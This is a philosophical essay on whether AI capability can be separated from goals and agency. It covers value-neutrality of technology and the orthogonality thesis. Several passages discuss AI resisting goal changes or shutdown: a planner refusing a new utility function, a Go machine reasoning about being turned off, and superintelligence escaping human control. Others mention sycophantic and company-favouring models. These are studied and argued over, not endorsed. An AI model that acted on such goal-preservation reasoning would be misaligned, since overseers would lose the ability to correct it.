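# Free Will, Goals and Powerful Computing: Whether Agency Can Be Separated from Capability

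## What capability, goals, agency and choice mean

Computing systems predict, plan and act for people with different purposes. A route planner that guides an ambulance to a patient would guide robbers to a bank just as quickly. From cases like this, many people conclude that who chooses the destination matters morally, not how well the program finds the way. This conclusion combines two claims that need to be examined separately. The first, about value, is that the moral character of a powerful system depends only on the goals that direct it. The second, about engineering, is that people can build such a system without building anything that pursues goals.

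If agency can be separated from capability, humans hold all the goals, the machine holds none, and the ambulance and bank examples fairly represent the whole subject. If it cannot, the machine will hold some of the goals, and it matters where those goals come from and whether the machine could ever choose against them. Humans are a useful comparison because evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, and people sometimes choose against both.

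Capability is how well a system can predict, plan and bring about results, whatever the results are. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. For example, a courier wants a full tank only to make deliveries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize these terms in AI. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis.

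Agency is selecting actions because of the outcomes the agent expects from them, and it comes in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes it as a profile of seven capacities rather than ranking agents on a single scale: representing the surroundings and the available behaviours, having goals or a value function, combining these into expected values, selecting behaviour on that basis, planning, learning from the gap between expectation and result, and doing all of this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this profile. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts up when dust gathers has some of it, as does a sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a spot on the reef to anchor. A program that identifies protein structures is far more impressive than either, but Chai and Railton note that people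 do not usually count it as an agent because it only predicts. Capability without much agency therefore already exists in narrow systems, but it is disputed whether it can exist in general ones.

Software engineers use the word "agent" more loosely, for a program that carries out tasks on its own. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, caution that philosophers instead use "agency" to mean a capacity to act that involves intentions and other mental states. A product called an "agent" may have a lot of agency in this sense or very little.

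Choice, in the minimal sense, means selecting one action from several, which a route planner does every time it runs. To judge whether a choice is also free, List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, looks for goal-directed agency, alternative possibilities and control over the action.

### The standard model of a choosing system

Decision theory has a compact model of such a selection. The system faces a set of possible actions. For each action *a* it has a probability P(o|a), the chance of outcome *o* if it does *a*, and for each outcome it has a number U(o), the utility, which is how much that outcome counts by the system's goal. It multiplies the two, adds up the products, and performs the action with the highest total:

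chosen action = the *a* that maximises Σₒ P(o|a) × U(o)

P and the search over actions are the capability, and U is the goal. Chai and Railton's list contains the same parts in the same order, although they allow that an agent may also decide by criteria other than expected value.

For example, a delivery company's planner must send a van either through the town or along the ring road. It considers three outcomes, and the company could give it either of two utility functions. The figures are illustrative.

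| Outcome | P, town | P, ring road | U, speed only | U, speed and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.90 | 0.70 | 10 | 10 |
| Late | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 | −1,000 |

With the speed-only function, the town route scores 0.90 × 10 = 9 and the ring road scores 0.70 × 10 = 7, so the van goes through the town. If the value of a collision changes from 0 to −1,000 while the probabilities, routes and arithmetic stay the same, the town route falls to 9 − 20 = −11, the ring road stays at 7, and the van takes the ring road. The choice reverses for any collision value below −100.

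Making the planner more capable does not have the same effect as changing its scoring function. With a more detailed map, the planner finds a short cut through a pedestrian precinct that has a 0.97 chance of arriving on time and a 0.03 chance of a collision. The speed-only function gives the short cut 9.7, the highest score of the three routes, so the improved planner takes it and runs down more people than the old one did. The other function gives it 9.7 − 30 = −20.3, so the van keeps to the ring road.

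A decent U with a poor P also does harm, even though the model has so far favoured the view that everything depends on the goal. Suppose a planner has the safer utility function but wrongly estimates the risk of a collision in town at 0.001 and the chance of being late at 0.099. The town route then scores 9 − 1 = 8, which beats 7, so the van drives through the town, where the true risk is still 0.02. The model supports a narrower conclusion than the popular one: for a given U, more capability means more of whatever U rewards, and whether that is welcome depends on U.

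An outside observer may also be unable to tell why a planner chose a route. A van on the ring road may belong to a planner that counts collisions, or to one that scores routes only on speed and has the false belief that the town route is on time six times in ten, which gives it a score of 6 against the ring road's 7. Chai and Railton argue that behaviour greatly underdetermines the beliefs and preferences behind it, including when humans interpret other humans.

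The company that left collisions out of U made a mistake that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* warned people who start a machine that they cannot effectively interrupt to be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it" (Wiener, 1960). The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns war from a war game with badly drawn rules may win on points at the cost of national survival. Much of the argument depends on the machine's speed, because a badly described purpose is less dangerous when a person can correct the machine in time.

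Wiener also disputed the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in, and that machines must therefore stay under human control. He pointed to checkers programs that used the record of won and lost games to reweight their measures of a good position, such as pieces gained and mobility. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. In the terms above, such a program revised its instrumental goals, while its final goal, winning, stayed fixed.

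### How current systems are made

An engineer can open the delivery planner and edit U, but a large language model has no equivalent part to edit. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. In pretraining, developers run the network over huge amounts of text and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the "token" (a word or word fragment) that actually comes next. Post-training follows, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to it. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions or attempts tasks, people or programs score the results, and the weights are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. The weights then normally stay fixed, so the model's behaviour in use depends on them and on the text it is given, though Chai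 and Railton describe newer methods that let a model keep adapting. Developers also connect models to tools such as web search, payment services and code terminals, so that their output can trigger actions. In Chai and Railton's example, a person asks for a cinema ticket, and the agent looks up showtimes and reviews, considers what the person liked before, and buys the ticket.

The score in reinforcement learning is part of the training procedure and is not necessarily the model's goal, though it resembles U. It is used to change the weights, and nothing guarantees that the resulting network represents the score or ranks outcomes by it. Pretraining does not supply a separate U either. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the training objective, the log-probability of the data, as the starting point for a utility function that the analyst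 introduces. It also describes large models as seeming to encode behavioural tendencies that compete with one another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that a model that learns to imitate human argument picks up the writers' implicit values together with their knowledge. If that is right, the model learns P and U mixed together. Applying the formula to a trained network therefore assumes that P and U can be separated, and researchers have begun to test that assumption.

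A language model's goal can be more than a figure of speech, because researchers can sometimes find a trace of it inside the model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model prompts listing two to four small programming jobs and searched for an internal trace of the job it was about to start. They found it in 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. They could read the next job from these heads in words more than 90 per cent of the time, three tokens before the code for it began. When they transplanted the signal into a program in another language, the model usually wrote different code for the same operation.

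It is still not a U. The network could not carry one lasting state through dozens of tokens, and Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead kept returning to the task description and comparing it with the code so far. To test this, they replaced what a wider set of 250 heads read in the description, and the model switched to the substituted job about 94 per cent of the time. They located an instruction, supplied by a user, that the model reads repeatedly. They leave open whether this instruction counts as a goal. It does under theories that require only an explicit representation that causes behaviour, but not under theories that require a single state held throughout. Either way, a record of the next job in a prompt reveals little about any standing preferences that training may have left in the weights.

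Another approach infers U from choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted a utility ranking to the answers. The rankings were coherent and predicted choices not used in the fitting with 94 per cent accuracy on average. If such a ranking were the U in the formula, a model should write better when success would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. To test this, they presented writing and translation tasks as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who could not see which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for high-ranked outcomes 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

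The models had room to improve, because a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They may have treated the sponsor as a fiction, but harmful causes, offered in the same competition, made the work worse than no cause at all, so the text about consequences had some effect. Training against harmful requests might explain that effect without any weighing of outcomes. The null result also contrasts with earlier work, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and their refusals. The safest reading is that a utility function can fit a model's answers to one kind of question very well and have no detectable effect on how hard the model works.

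### User, developer and system

When people ask who chose what a system did, they may mean the user, the developer or the system itself. The user sets a task. The developer trains the model, decides what the training rewards and writes its standing instructions. The system selects the steps, and sometimes much more than the steps. In the delivery company, the dispatcher types in an address, the engineers who built the planner decided how much a possible collision counts against a route, and the planner picks the road. A dispatcher who has never heard of that collision setting chose to send the van but did not, in any morally significant sense, choose its route through the town.

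Chai and Railton say that humans still specify most of the end goals of AI agents, as a passenger names the destination of a driverless taxi, while the agents have latitude over sub-goals and plans. They do not think agency requires this limit, since natural agents also revise their end goals. Developers do not always get the behaviour they want. Chai and Railton cite a ChatGPT release that its maker withdrew because a change apparently meant to make the answers more supportive had made them sycophantic and less useful.

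Cheong and colleagues give a case in which the three are almost completely separate. A programmer asks a coding agent to add a feature. In writing it, the agent also settles how long the feature keeps people's data, whether personal details go into the logs, and whether a blind person can use the new page with a screen reader. The programmer, who is the user here, approves the change. The company that trained the agent never considered this feature. People's data will now stay on a server for a number of months that perhaps nobody deliberately chose.

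## Whether a powerful tool is neutral until someone chooses its use

If nobody chose how long the coding agent's new feature keeps people's data, it is unclear whose values the feature reflects. One answer is the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that software, like any tool, has no values to reflect, and that only its uses are good or bad. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry observed that GPS, which its inventors meant for launching nuclear missiles, now helps to deliver pizzas. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes both and notes that people often assert the thesis as obvious but seldom argue for it.

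### The case that values belong to people

In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, the philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014) argues that technology is value-neutral. He defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates a person or group to act. A bridge does not endorse anything. Its blueprint shows heights and depths, and a visitor to the site sees bricks and pavement, but nobody can point to the part that is the value. As Miller reconstructs the argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, an artefact could contain values in an interesting sense only if someone could identify them by examining it. Nobody can, so artefacts contain no values, or contain them only trivially.

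Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would contain. Nothing in the physical structure of Virginia Tech's football stadium, for example, gives a reason to choose one person's values over another's. The university's president may see the stadium as a symbol of prestige, while the players see it as a step toward a professional career and the students see it as a symbol of everything good about the university.

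Pitt accepts that engineers' values affect what they build. Engineers choosing between a proven method of casting a ceiling and a cheaper new one have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and the answer depends on how they weigh safety against cost. But people weigh risks this way in every decision, so Pitt considers this a fact about human decisions rather than about ceilings. He suspects that people who find values in machines want something other than themselves to blame. Iba (2014) likewise directs all criticism at what humans do, though his title, *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, indicates that a neutralist need not think technology is harmless.

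A drug-discovery program illustrates the thesis better than a hammer does, because a single setting separates its opposite uses. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was preparing a talk for an arms-control conference in Switzerland on how people could misuse AI drug-discovery tools. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company changed its own software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and the program designed 40,000 highly toxic molecules. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) puts the time at under six hours. Nobody made any of the substances. The company had reversed one term in U, part of the decision formula, and kept everything the program had learned about chemistry.

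The episode partly supports the view that a tool is neutral until someone chooses its use, because the same chemical knowledge served healing and poisoning equally well and a person had to decide between them. It gives less support to the claim that the program was neutral as the company had built it, because the program scored poisons lower and so favored medicines over weapons. If any part of the program was neutral, it was the part that remains without the objective, and that part cannot search for anything on its own.

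People often describe such software as "dual use". In *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology*, the science writer Philip Ball objects to the phrase, arguing that people who use it tacitly assume the technology is neutral. An essay in OEB Insights distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium that "neutral" might describe, and argues that no technology is ever simply at rest, because its designers had certain people and uses in mind. Heyndels considers a weaker version of the neutrality thesis that would fit dual use, in which artefacts embody conflicting values that cancel out. He doubts that adding up values in this way makes sense, or that they would always cancel out.

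### Bridges, benches and tomato harvesters

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, defended the opposite view, that people can judge machines and structures for their political qualities as well as their efficiency. AcaWiki's short summary of the essay distinguishes features that require a particular way of organising people from features that only encourage it. Winner did not think technology drives history by itself. He saw "an obvious wisdom" in the maxim that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, but he did not think it was the whole truth.

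Winner's best-known example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. He claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low so that buses could not pass, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. If this is right, Moses had to make the choice only once, and the bridges kept excluding people after he left office. But in 1999 Bernward Joerges, and separately Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, disputed the history. Miller treats the story as true for the sake of argument. Heyndels explains that a critic may do this because Pitt claims that artefacts cannot embody values, and a possible counterexample is enough to refute that claim, even if it never happened.

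Treating the bridge as imaginary preserves the logic of the example, but an imaginary bridge cannot show how often real engineers build politics into their designs. Even if the story were true, Pitt could still say that the racism was in Moses and that the bridge was only low.

The mechanical tomato harvester, another of Winner's cases, could have concentrated tomato farming in fewer hands even if everyone who bought one wanted only a cheaper harvest. *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (Morrow, 2013) explains how. The machine saved money only for farms large enough to justify buying one. Those farms sold their tomatoes for less and the market price fell, so a small farmer picking by hand at the same speed as before had to pick more tomatoes to earn a hundred dollars. The harvester therefore shifted income and land to the larger farms.

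Cost can also determine who can have a technology. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, recalls George Orwell's view that tanks favour despotism because they are complex and expensive, while muskets and rifles are inherently democratic. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Stanley's first thought was that large language models looked like tanks. The comparison depends on how many organisations can afford to build such a model, so it could weaken as costs fall, even if what the models do stays the same.

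Miller's reply to Pitt starts with the definition of a value. If a value is an act of endorsement, Pitt's claim that objects contain no values is true by definition. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Heyndels makes a related correction by distinguishing a value, such as fairness, from a person's endorsement of it, which is an attitude toward that value.

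Miller then offers a test. An artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, the function needs certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Some city benches have high bars between the seats that stop homeless people from lying down, and there may be no other good reason for the bars. A kitchen knife fails the test because a sharp edge has many innocent justifications, but Miller's argument requires only that some artefacts be value-laden. If his test extends to software, the drug program also meets it, since the toxicity penalty is there because medicines should not poison people.

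Heyndels thinks that several of Miller's arguments fail, but he reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Pitt looks for values using the vocabulary of physics, such as weight and colour. That vocabulary cannot describe a hammer as broken either, because "broken" means that the hammer no longer does what it is for. Biologists establish by observation that the heart's function is to pump blood, and investigators can establish the function of the bars on a bench in a similar way. If the bars' function is to exclude people, the investigators have found the value.

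Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing to how long artefacts last. A committee can reverse a decision the next morning, but a built object is harder to change. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it. Code can be nearly as hard to change. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that read eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal, and organisations hesitate to replace such systems because the people who understood them are gone.

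### When a harmful act becomes cheaper

Morrow argues against neutrality without relying on the claim that tools contain values. He treats an invention as something that reduces the time, effort, unpleasantness or money involved in reaching a goal. For example, a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York goes to the local amateur production. When a fast train cuts the journey to one hour, she goes to Broadway instead. The train has not forced her to travel or changed her preferences, but those preferences now lead to a different choice.

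Harmful acts can become cheaper in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 office workers could discredit a rival with a faked voice recording. Each has a fixed gain from doing so and a fixed penalty of conscience, which Morrow suggests for modelling people with mixed motives. A worker makes the recording if the gain minus the penalty exceeds the cost.

| Workers | Gain | Penalty of conscience | Gain minus penalty | Cost 80 | Cost 50 | Cost 10 |
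|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | fake | fake | fake |
| 40 | 70 | 10 | 60 | refrain | fake | fake |
| 350 | 40 | 20 | 20 | refrain | refrain | fake |
| 600 | 30 | 60 | −30 | refrain | refrain | refrain |
| **Number who fake** | | | | **10** | **50** | **400** |

When a convincing fake requires an actor and a studio, it costs 80, and ten workers each make one. Voice-cloning software lowers the cost to 50 and then to 10, and the number of workers who make a fake rises to 50 and then to 400, although nobody has become greedier or less scrupulous. The software does not control anyone either, since 600 workers would refuse even if the fake were free. Stronger scruples would also help. If their scruples imposed a penalty of 30 instead of 20, the 350 workers who start at the lowest cost would refrain. But a manager who blamed the 390 additional fakes on bad character could not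 explain why they began when the software arrived.

A neutralist can reply that the harm still depended on 400 choices, and that all 400 people wanted something they should not have wanted. This reply answers the example because Morrow's thesis allows for such cases. In his version, an invention can do more harm than good only if people have "vicious" preferences that bear on its use, or if decent people use it in ignorance. A preference is vicious if others may condemn a person simply for having it, as with the desire to ruin a colleague with a forgery. Ignorance covers cases like thalidomide, the anti-nausea drug whose makers and users did not foresee its disastrous side effects.

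To refute the thesis, Morrow therefore needs decent people who know what they are doing. He uses fishing as his case, which a small example can illustrate. Ten boats share a fishery. If more than three exceed their quota, the stock collapses and each boat loses 10. The extra fish are worth 5 to a boat but cost 7 to catch with traditional gear, so no owner tries. Industrial gear cuts that cost to 1, which leaves a profit of 4. An owner who sees four others exceeding their quota gains 4 by joining them and saves nothing by holding back, because the stock will collapse anyway. Once all ten overfish, each is 6 worse off than before the new gear arrived, but an owner who stopped alone would be 10 worse off.

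These owners want to earn a living, and they understand exactly what is happening. Morrow sees the same pattern in suburban sprawl, climate change and nuclear arms races. He also describes cases in which people harm only themselves by giving too much weight to the near future. Television immediately made evenings at home more enjoyable, and many people gave up pursuits, such as learning an instrument, that would have rewarded them more in the long run.

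The neutralist may still blame the owners, arguing that a good person sacrifices private gain for the common good. Morrow answers that morality does not demand endless sacrifice, especially when the sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. In the example, an owner who stopped alone would save none of the stock. Even if the preference deserves condemnation, nearly everyone has it and nobody knows how to remove it. Morrow compares the neutralist to someone who blames the human body's susceptibility to a toxic insecticide rather than the chemical itself.

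The neutrality thesis is true if it means only that technology has no effects until people use it or react to it. But that is as true of nerve gas as of umbrellas, so it cannot help anyone decide what to build. Morrow imagines a website about political candidates. If the information takes time and expertise to extract, organised interests will use the site and ordinary voters will not. If it is easy to read, some voters will use it too. A designer can predict this difference without knowing any particular visitor's moral character. Once a neutralist takes such predictions into account, the remaining dispute is mostly about who deserves blame, which is a separate question.

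Morrow does not conclude that society should restrain inventors. The effects of an invention are hard to foresee, and punishing engineers for other people's misuse would frighten many of them away from new work. The toxic-molecule exercise led its participants to more modest proposals, which King's College London lists as ethical training for science students, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and access to models through a controlled interface, with the code available only on request. Ethical training is meant to strengthen guilt as a deterrent. Controlled access makes misuse harder and can deter people whom ethics courses don't reach.

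### Tools with trained dispositions

Bridges and fishing gear do not choose anything. According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the obvious way for a technology to stop being neutral is to have agency, because it would then have its own preferences and act on them.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue that Pitt's own premises count against the neutrality of artificial agents. They note that for Pitt a value ranks states of affairs and motivates action, and that razors and sea dikes have no values because they make no decisions. An artificial agent does make decisions. For instance, an automated trader can mislead the market by placing large orders that it will cancel, or it can refrain. Swoboda and Lauwaert examine the use of an "artificial conscience" and of instructions to behave ethically to make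 an agent prefer the honest option. In text-based games, agents with either addition behaved more ethically than agents without it. They add that if technology were necessarily neutral, nobody could give an AI system moral values even in principle, and research on doing so would be futile.

Pitt could answer that the games reflected their designers' values indirectly, as a speed bump reflects the town council's. He could add that the language models Zhou and Ackerman tested did the ranking that is part of having a value, but that the models' writing showed no sign of the other part, motivation. This reply protects Pitt's definition, but not the practical claim most people have in mind. Swoboda and Lauwaert take that claim to be that a design, by itself, gives no reason to expect results in line with a value. If developers have successfully trained a model to refuse requests for weapons, its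 design does give such a reason, whether or not the model wants anything.

Someone has to choose what to train. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that companies practise philosophy whenever they select training data, choose an architecture or, above all, use people's ratings to adjust a model. It also finds that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human values, mostly borrow their idea of a value from economics and express it as a utility function. The delivery company did the same when it assigned a value of −1,000 to a pedestrian's safety.

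*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate a model that favours no one. A neutral stance toward a conflict often benefits the stronger party, people with biases produce and select the data, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer. Even a perfectly balanced model would not be neutral in Pitt's sense, because even-handedness is itself a value that the developers would have deliberately built in.

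Judgments about capability also depend partly on values. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) criticises attempts to define intelligence without reference to values, arguing that any definition assumes which abilities are desirable. Defining capability as the ability to bring about results of any kind avoids this problem in theory, but anyone who builds a test still has to decide which results to count. That decision affects which systems people call powerful, but it does not give the systems a goal.

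A more direct test of neutrality is whether a tool favours its maker's commercial interests. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that created them. It calls a technology neutral if it serves the manufacturer's goals only in ways that also benefit the user, as a hammer does. Many AI companies say that their models are neutral or that they are working to make them so, and xAI has described its model Grok as "politically neutral". The slant may not be deliberate, since a pattern in the answers does not show why training produced it. Its effect could still be large, because models can run continuously and cost less than human persuaders. A person can use such a model for a good purpose, such as learning about a scandal at the company that made it, and still receive an answer that favours the company.

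## Whether greater intelligence brings better goals

The orthogonality thesis is the main reason to doubt that greater intelligence would give a machine better goals. People often hope that a system clever enough to threaten anyone would also be clever enough to see that it should not. Similarly, one might expect a more intelligent model to notice that its answers favour the company that made it, and to stop slanting them. If these hopes are right, it matters less who chooses a machine's goals, because a sufficiently capable machine would replace bad goals by itself.

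### From Hume to Bostrom and Armstrong

The thesis goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A woman who believes that the last bus leaves at eleven walks to the stop only if she wants to go home. She can work out by reasoning which stop is nearest, or that the bus has already gone, but on Hume's view reasoning cannot make her want to go home. In the decision formula, reasoning improves P and the search over actions, while U has to come from somewhere else.

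Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which amounts to capability. He thinks this skill does not favour any particular goal, so a highly intelligent artificial mind could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculating the digits of pi for ever. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

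Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them, or a machine could become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. He also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be superb at planning, which is what makes a system powerful.

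In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complicated to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. His main argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that pursues whatever utility function it is given. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need impossible amounts of computing power, but Armstrong imagines giving such an agent the task of designing a machine that could exist and would serve the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis for some goal must believe that both this agent and a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design such a machine.

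He adds a more everyday argument about machines of roughly human ability. People threatened with a gun will work hard to push buttons in a particular sequence, even if they don't care about buttons. An engineer could build the same kind of threat into a single program by combining a planner whose main goal is to keep running with a simple monitor that erases the planner if it pushes too few buttons. The whole program would then pursue button-pushing with all the planner's intelligence. One could object that button-pushing is only an instrumental goal for the planner, since removing the monitor would still serve its main goal better. Armstrong expects that a planner anything like a human would soon adopt button-pushing as a goal of its own.

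### Possible pairings and likely pairings

All of this concerns what could exist, not how common it is. Surgical skill does not rule out hating one's patients, for example, but one cannot infer from this how many of a hospital's surgeons hate theirs.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who discuss AI risk shift between claims of very different strength. The weakest is that almost any pairing of intelligence and motive is possible. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI. The strongest is that intelligence and motives have almost nothing to do with each other, so a superintelligence would draw its goals more or less at random from an enormous range and would almost certainly be hostile to human life. According to the essay, arguments for the weakest claim have virtually no bearing on the other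 two. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about mere possibility. These polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, but the reversal suggests that the word "orthogonality" does not make clear to readers which claim is meant.

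Bostrom himself notes in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice. He also claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. As the essay points out, this amounts to claiming that some combinations are likelier than others. The claim is also somewhat dated, because Bostrom wrote before developers began training general systems on human writing. A developer who starts from such a system will probably find it easier to produce a passable imitation of human values than an AI whose only goal is to count sand.

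Armstrong argues against "convergence", the idea that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers who wanted some other goal would try hard to prevent this drift, so convergence requires all of them to fail even when they expect the drift. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also asks why design errors should narrow the range of goals when they might just as easily widen it.

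The forum essay argues that Armstrong has refuted only the claim that convergence is inevitable, and that there could still be a strong tendency towards it. Most developers want a machine that people can live with, and if such a machine is about as easy to build as any other, most machines will be of that kind. Alternatively, the only practical way to build general intelligence might involve copying human brains, including their motives. But in both cases the good goals would come from the developers or the brains they copy, rather than from intelligence itself.

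The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a stronger claim for intelligence. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but he rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. If two axes meet at a right angle, a point can move along one without moving along the other. If the angle is slightly smaller, moving along one also moves the point some way along the other. Aaronson thinks intelligence and good goals are related in this second way, and that when they are completely separate, someone has usually made an effort to separate them.

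His main argument is that if intelligence and goals were independent in practice, education would only make people better at getting what they already wanted, and nobody could regard it as a means of moral improvement. But he believes education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and he credits it with widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He therefore rejects the practical thesis. He admits exceptions, saying the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan, who spread nuclear weapons technology, had never learned how to build a bomb.

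The argument is weakest where it infers from independence that education is useless. A child who learns that theft makes its victims miserable may stop stealing because she already cared about other people's misery but hadn't realized she was causing it. Her P has improved, and the same U now leads her to behave better. Education could improve most people's conduct this way even if it never changed their final goals, because most people already care about others. It would not improve the conduct of a machine that didn't care about others. Aaronson could reply that education also changes what people care about for its own sake. Perhaps it does, but the two effects are hard to separate in the history of abolition.

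Aaronson's other evidence comes from the Second World War, which he describes as a test of the thesis on the scale of a civilisation. He argues that most professors who became Nazis were second-rate, while physicists of the first rank despised Hitler, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. The test is flawed because many of the great scientists on the Allied side were Jewish, and they did not need exceptional intelligence to oppose a regime that threatened their lives. Everyone in the sample also had a human upbringing. The evidence may show that intelligence and decency go together in people who already have human feelings, but it does not show that intelligence would produce decency in a being without those feelings.

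### Whether a general reasoner would reconsider its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI endangers humanity's existence from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

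A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence like a human's, but greater. The claim about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to an end someone has supplied. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds clever ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess against a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. AIXI could not do this because it cannot revise its reward function, so Müller and Cannon would not accept it as an example of general intelligence.

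Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and could even consider killing everyone to improve its chances. Yet they apparently suppose it could not think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so a system that exceeds humans in nearly everything should be able to do the same.

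*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) answers that a machine can consider a thought without being led to accept it. A superintelligent machine could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would lead it to reject the idea. It could also consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking one. But if "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", and the number of wins is the same either way, the claim is false, and greater intelligence will only make the machine more certain of that.

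Müller and Cannon had anticipated a similar reply. They argue that if any goal is as good as any other, reflecting on goals is pointless and the thesis is safe, but that people who rely on this relativism should openly state and defend it. Häggström concedes that his reading of "better" may be too narrow and that moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, would complicate it.

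His account of why an agent would keep its goal does not depend on what "better" means. An agent deciding whether to change its goal makes that decision using the goal it already has. For example, the delivery planner that scores routes only on speed gives the route through the town a 9. If it adopted the other utility function, the one that counts collisions, it would take the ring road, which its present function scores at only 7. Since 9 is higher than 7, it would reject an engineer's offer to switch functions. Knowing more about ethics would not change those scores.

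Suppose instead that the city impounds every van whose planner ignores collisions. Keeping the old function now scores 0 and adopting the new one still scores 7, so the planner changes its goal. In Häggström's own example, a stronger machine threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the machine promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Accepting yields more paperclips than refusing, so the maximiser agrees. Häggström concludes that superintelligent agents could change their final goals but would rarely do so outside special situations like this one.

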